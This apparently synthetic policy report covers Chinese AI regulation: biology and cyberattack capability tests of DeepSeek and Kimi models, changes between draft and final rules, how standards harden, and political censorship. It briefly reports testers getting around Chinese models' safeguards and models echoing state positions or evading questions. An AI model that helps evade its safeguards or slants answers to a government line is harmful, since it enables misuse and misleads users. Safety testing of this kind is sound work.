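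| Do models have expert biological knowledge? | Concordia AI: DeepSeek V4 Pro beat human baselines on some tests | CNAS: DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6% | Largely. Both compared models with people on biological questions |

Chinese and foreign testers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Concordia AI and CNAS both found that a DeepSeek model could outperform people on specialised biology questions. Neither result proves that a beginner could use the model to make a biological weapon, because making one also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

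Concordia AI and Anthropic tested different Chinese models with different methods, and both were able to get around the safeguards. This makes it less likely that either result is due to one model with unusually weak safeguards or to a competitor's bias.

A direct comparison would be most useful for cyberattacks. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro could not complete an attack on a live target, while the British institute found Kimi K3.1 Pro very capable on simulated networks. Kimi may be better at hacking, or live targets may be harder to attack than simulated ones. To find out, the two testers would have to run the same tasks on the same version of each model, with the same guardrails.

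## Does the state direct self-regulation, or do companies shape the rules?

The state chooses the goals, and companies mainly influence the details. Chinese regulators have repeatedly softened duties that companies would have struggled to meet between the draft and final versions of a rule. They have softened requirements on political content much less, and in 2026 they strengthened protections for children while relaxing other parts of the same rule.

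### Three accounts of who is in charge

Some writers see self-regulation as a way for companies to carry out state policy. China Media Project takes this view of the December 2024 safety commitments, describing the idea of safety behind them as "a Party-led initiative that puts political security first". State institutes organise most of the pledges and run many of the tests, which supports this view.

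Chinese companies never published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and deference to the government may be one reason. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast host who spent two weeks in the country in July 2026 guesses that companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. He doesn't name the people he spoke to, so the guess is hard to check.

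Other writers emphasise the influence of companies and experts. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that Chinese officials issue narrow rules quickly and often leave the details to technical standards, which companies, researchers and officials shape together. In the Differentiated Understanding interview *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, he said that Xi does not write AI rules himself, and that scholars, bureaucrats and companies fill in the details but don't push for anything the top leaders clearly oppose.

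Companies sometimes refuse to cooperate with the state. Alibaba and Tencent declined to hand over customers' loan data for a national credit-scoring scheme, as Jeffrey Ding recalls in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. An academic working paper, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, finds more collaboration than coercion, with the state acting as investor, regulator and customer.

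In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) offers a third account, in which regulators hold back to support growth. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. But the rules give agencies and courts wide discretion, and the government can regulate more strictly later. Zhang relies mainly on legal texts and earlier crackdowns, so her evidence is stronger on what the rules require than on how officials enforce them.

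Some companies both signed the December 2024 commitments and helped write the generative AI standard. They may be following the Party's definition of safety, but they also had a chance to influence the standard's text, so this overlap fits either account. Changes between drafts and final rules are better evidence of who shaped the rules, because they show what regulators were willing to give up.

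### The 2023 Interim Measures, draft and final

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies on 10 July. The table draws on Zhang's comparison of the two texts and on Sun and Zeng's more detailed one in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

| Subject | April draft | Final text | Effect on companies |
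|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (Article 2) | Unclear whether it covered internal use | Exempts organisations that do not offer the service to the public in mainland China | Easier |
| Training data (Article 7) | Providers must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities | Easier |
| Illegal output (draft Article 15, final Article 14) | Adjust the model within three months to prevent a repeat | No deadline, but providers must act promptly and report the content | Mixed |
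| Security assessment (final Article 17) | Every public service | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people | Easier |
| User profiling (final Article 11) | Banned | No general ban | Easier |
| Misuse by users (draft Article 19, final Article 14) | Suspend or end the service | Providers may give a warning or limit functions instead | Easier |
| Penalties (draft Article 20, final Article 21) | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension, with no fines or termination under the Measures themselves | Easier |
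| Inspections (draft Article 17, final Article 19) | Describe data, algorithms and technical systems | Fewer topics, but providers must also give technical and data support | Mixed |
| User agreements (Article 9) | Not required | Required | Harder |
| Foreign services (Articles 2 and 20) | Not clearly covered | Covered if people in mainland China can use them; the CAC can have them blocked | Harder for foreign companies |

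Most changes helped industry. The final text added three articles promoting innovation, including through support for domestic chips, shared computing resources and public training data. But the duty to uphold "core socialist values" remained, and Sun and Zeng note that it now appears to apply to users as well as providers. Some of the relief was smaller than it looks, because in practice nearly all public chatbots still need a security assessment.

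A national standard later narrowed a concession on training data. The draft Measures would have required all sources of training data to comply with China's information controls, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. That could have delayed new models by months, because developers relied on material from the wider internet. The final Measures applied the controls only to publicly visible output. The national standard, GB/T 45654, then brought back a limit on illegal and unhealthy content in each source. ChinAI reports that an early version of the standard had also required a blacklist of sources, but later drafts dropped this requirement.

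### What caused the changes

The evidence that companies caused these changes is mostly indirect. Sun and Zeng write that feedback "appears" to have played a role, and name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, as well as research institutes tied to bodies such as MIIT. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies, but the newspaper does not link her remark to a particular clause.

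There are at least two other explanations. Zhang thinks the final text was a compromise between the CAC and other parts of the government, in which supporters of AI development prevailed. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the April draft a "makeshift effort", so officials may have removed some clauses because they had written them in a hurry.

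The dates are consistent with all three explanations. The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period ended, which left little time to study detailed comments. Publication took another seven weeks, perhaps because six more agencies had to agree. The new articles on chips and computing closely match the work of MIIT and the planning commission. Companies probably had more influence on the removal of unworkable duties, such as guaranteeing that all training data was accurate.

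### The companion rule, draft and final

The CAC released its draft on companion chatbots on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments until 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation on draft Interim Measures*. The final version followed on 10 April. Concordia AI found that it had become softer overall but stricter about children:

| Subject | December draft | April final | Effect on companies |
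|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (Article 2) | Human-like services that interact emotionally with users | Only "continuous emotional interaction", with exemptions for everyday tools | Easier |
| Encouraged uses (Article 6) | Cultural transmission and elderly care | Adds childcare and support for special groups | Easier |
| Emergencies (Article 13) | A human must take over the conversation | The provider must intervene, offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Easier |
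| Harmful content for minors (Article 8) | No separate ban | Bans content that could, for example, lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour | Harder |
| Protection by age (Article 14) | One mode for all minors | Several modes; parental consent for children under 14 | Harder |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors (Article 14) | Not banned outright | Banned | Harder |

The narrower scope could exclude many products. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) had interpreted the draft as covering personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots as well as companions.

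Before the final text came out, Chen He, who manages data compliance at a Chinese securities firm, predicted that AI companies would collectively raise concerns and that the rule would change significantly. His main example was a clause requiring companies to get users' separate consent before training models on their conversations. The generative AI standard lets companies use this data by default if users can reach the off switch within four clicks. Chen suspected that many users would refuse if asked directly, and that companies would lose data that is already scarce.

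Ding, who translated Chen's article, predicted that regulators would also weaken a clause requiring training data to reflect core socialist values. Concordia AI's list of softened provisions includes neither clause. But Concordia AI had correctly expected the final rule to drop duties that companies could not easily carry out at scale, such as having a human take over every dangerous conversation. These forecasts show that specialists could tell which duties were impractical. They are weaker evidence that lobbying removed those duties, because officials could have recognized the problems themselves.

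The final rule still severely affected some products. On 15 July, the day it took effect, China's two largest AI platforms shut down services that let users create custom AI personas, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Millions of people had built relationships with these personas, and users had only ten days' notice. The rule on AI ethics reviews became stricter between the draft and final versions.

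### How lenient are the regulators?

Zhang argues that the government softened the Interim Measures in 2023 because economic growth was weak and investors still remembered the crackdown on technology companies. In November 2020, regulators had published strict draft rules on online lending. The next day, the authorities suspended the share offering of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company, and draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms followed about a week later. The crackdown eventually wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies. In Zhang's view, relaxing the Measures signalled to investors, officials and judges that the government now wanted AI to grow.

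The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises her theory as a cycle of lax regulation, sudden crackdown and lax regulation again. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes a cycle, tracing Chinese AI policy through four eras since 2017. It attributes the swings to leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. After DeepSeek's success, confidence recovered while growth remained weak. This was the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions, so the next swing is harder to predict.

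Regulators slowed approvals for certain autonomous driving systems after three students died in a crash involving Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, the New York Times reports. Carmakers had expected approval in 2025 and were preparing for mass production. Companies know they cannot rely on leniency. When Zhipu applied to list its shares, it warned investors that regulators might not always find it compliant with the AI rules. Such warnings are common in share offerings, but this one fits Zhang's point about discretion.

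But Sheehan calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world, so "lenient" poorly describes the system as a whole. Some companies waited months for permission to launch, and others abandoned generative AI for industrial products. According to The Cognitive Revolution, companies with new chatbots could not launch them for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the standards. Zhang's argument explains why final rules are softer than drafts better than it shows that companies face little regulation. She also wrote before the labelling and companion rules, which add protections for the public.

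### How requirements harden

One might expect a requirement to begin as a pledge or guide, become a standard and end up as a binding rule. This order would let officials learn what works and agree on a test before adding penalties. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in case studies of autonomous driving and financial AI, where local experiments developed into national standards.

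The main AI safety requirements have mostly followed a different order:

| Subject | First step | Next steps | Latest or expected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content labels | Binding rule on deepfakes, in force January 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 | Mandatory standard and labelling measures, September 2025 |
| Generative AI services | Binding Interim Measures, August 2023 | Technical document TC260-003, February 2024; company pledge, December 2024 | Recommended standard GB/T 45654, November 2025 |
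| Companion chatbots | Binding measures, in force July 2026 | Mandatory standard in drafting | Approval of the standard expected in April 2027 |
| Agents | Company pledge, February 2026 | Joint policy opinions, May 2026; practice guide, July 2026 | Mandatory standard in drafting, December 2026 |

For labels, generative AI and companion chatbots, a binding rule came first and the standard added the details. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* shows that the CAC had drafted the deepfake rule by January 2022. The Interim Measures then repeated that rule's labelling duty, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. Companies had to label AI content for more than two and a half years before a mandatory standard specified the size and position of the labels.

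Work on rules and standards also overlaps. Between May and July 2023, while the Interim Measures were still unpublished, TC260 released two lists of 48 planned standards, three of them on generative AI. Sun and Zeng think TC260 intended these three to shape how officials would enforce the Measures.

Standards for AI agents come closest to the expected order, but the sequence is unfinished and not entirely in order. WG9 was already discussing a mandatory standard in March 2026, more than three months before TC260 published its practice guide. TC260 proposed eight further agent standards that spring, six of which have priority for the next one to two years.

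A requirement can also become weaker when it moves into a higher-ranking document. For example, the assessment rules in TC260-003 became reference methods in GB/T 45654. For frontier risks, the sequence has stalled at the early stages, because no dedicated standard has followed the pledges and the safety framework.

Political priorities help explain the difference. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) studied China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and found that information control was a central goal of all three. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argues more broadly that regulators step in quickly when a technology begins to cause public concern. Both explanations fit chatbots and deepfakes, which many people had already used or seen. Severe frontier risks have not yet caused a comparable public scandal in China, and agents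 promise economic gains that a hasty rule could reduce.

### Does "safety" mainly protect political control?

Critics say the official idea of safety mainly protects the Communist Party. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, calls information control a "core design requirement" of Chinese AI governance. The rules provide some evidence for this, since the generative AI standard lists violations of core socialist values first among its risks.

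China Media Project examined sample test questions that one of the main bodies behind the standard helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights and negative foreign opinion of China as possible threats, the first to state power and the second to national security. The project's researcher then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 named no programmes and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, but also promoted government-sponsored projects.

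One question is not enough to tell how often models censor their answers. But the researcher used DeepSeek's model through another company's service, so the answer probably came from the model's training rather than from a filter DeepSeek had added.

Wang cites broader tests. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Chinese models refused questions, gave evasive answers or repeated official positions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Three European assessments found political distortions on subjects beyond China's domestic affairs, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In Uganda, a local-language chatbot built on Qwen3 repeated Beijing's preferred views and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. A downloaded model can therefore keep its political training after losing the developer's safety filters.

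These findings show that the system produces censorship, but not that censorship is officials' only concern. The same agencies also protect children, restrict the use of personal data and require labels that help people recognise deepfakes.

### Could the same system handle frontier risks?

The main reply to the critics is that China could also use the system it has built against frontier risks. Officials understood little about algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, Sheehan writes, but they have since spent years designing tests and reviewing the results. Companies now deal with the CAC every week and sometimes every day, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The CAC can keep a chatbot offline over its answers about Taiwan, and it could use the same power against a chatbot that helps design a biological weapon.

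But the system would need major changes. It regulates services, while many frontier risks come from models that anyone can download. The Cognitive Revolution's host found that Chinese officials and researchers seemed confident that the government could remove a dangerous open model inside China, for example by pressuring cloud providers. Other countries would have much less chance of removing their copies. China would also need testers who can access models before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill to do this testing, but Asia Society found little public evidence that the lab can legally demand this access from companies like Alibaba or DeepSeek.

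Observers also disagree about how much officials want to use the system this way. Two Asia Society contributors came away from the same conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin reported that regulators were still focused on content and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to succeed, though cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse might be possible. Paul Triolo thought that Xi's speech on AI safety was groundbreaking and that China's network of testing institutions was maturing. Some sceptics suspect that "loss of control" in such speeches means loss of social control. The podcast host thinks that reading is incomplete, because Xi also spoke of keeping AI itself under human control.

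Sheehan sees growing official concern about severe risks but no binding rules that deal with them. In his interview, he suggested that a government that thinks its companies are behind will worry less about dangers that others will meet first. That reason is weaker now that British government testers have found that a Chinese open-weight model can attack simulated networks as well as one of Anthropic's restricted models. The CAC could begin to address these risks through the filing process. Providers already have to write test questions for every risk in GB/T 45654, and TC260 could add weapons and cyberattacks to the list.
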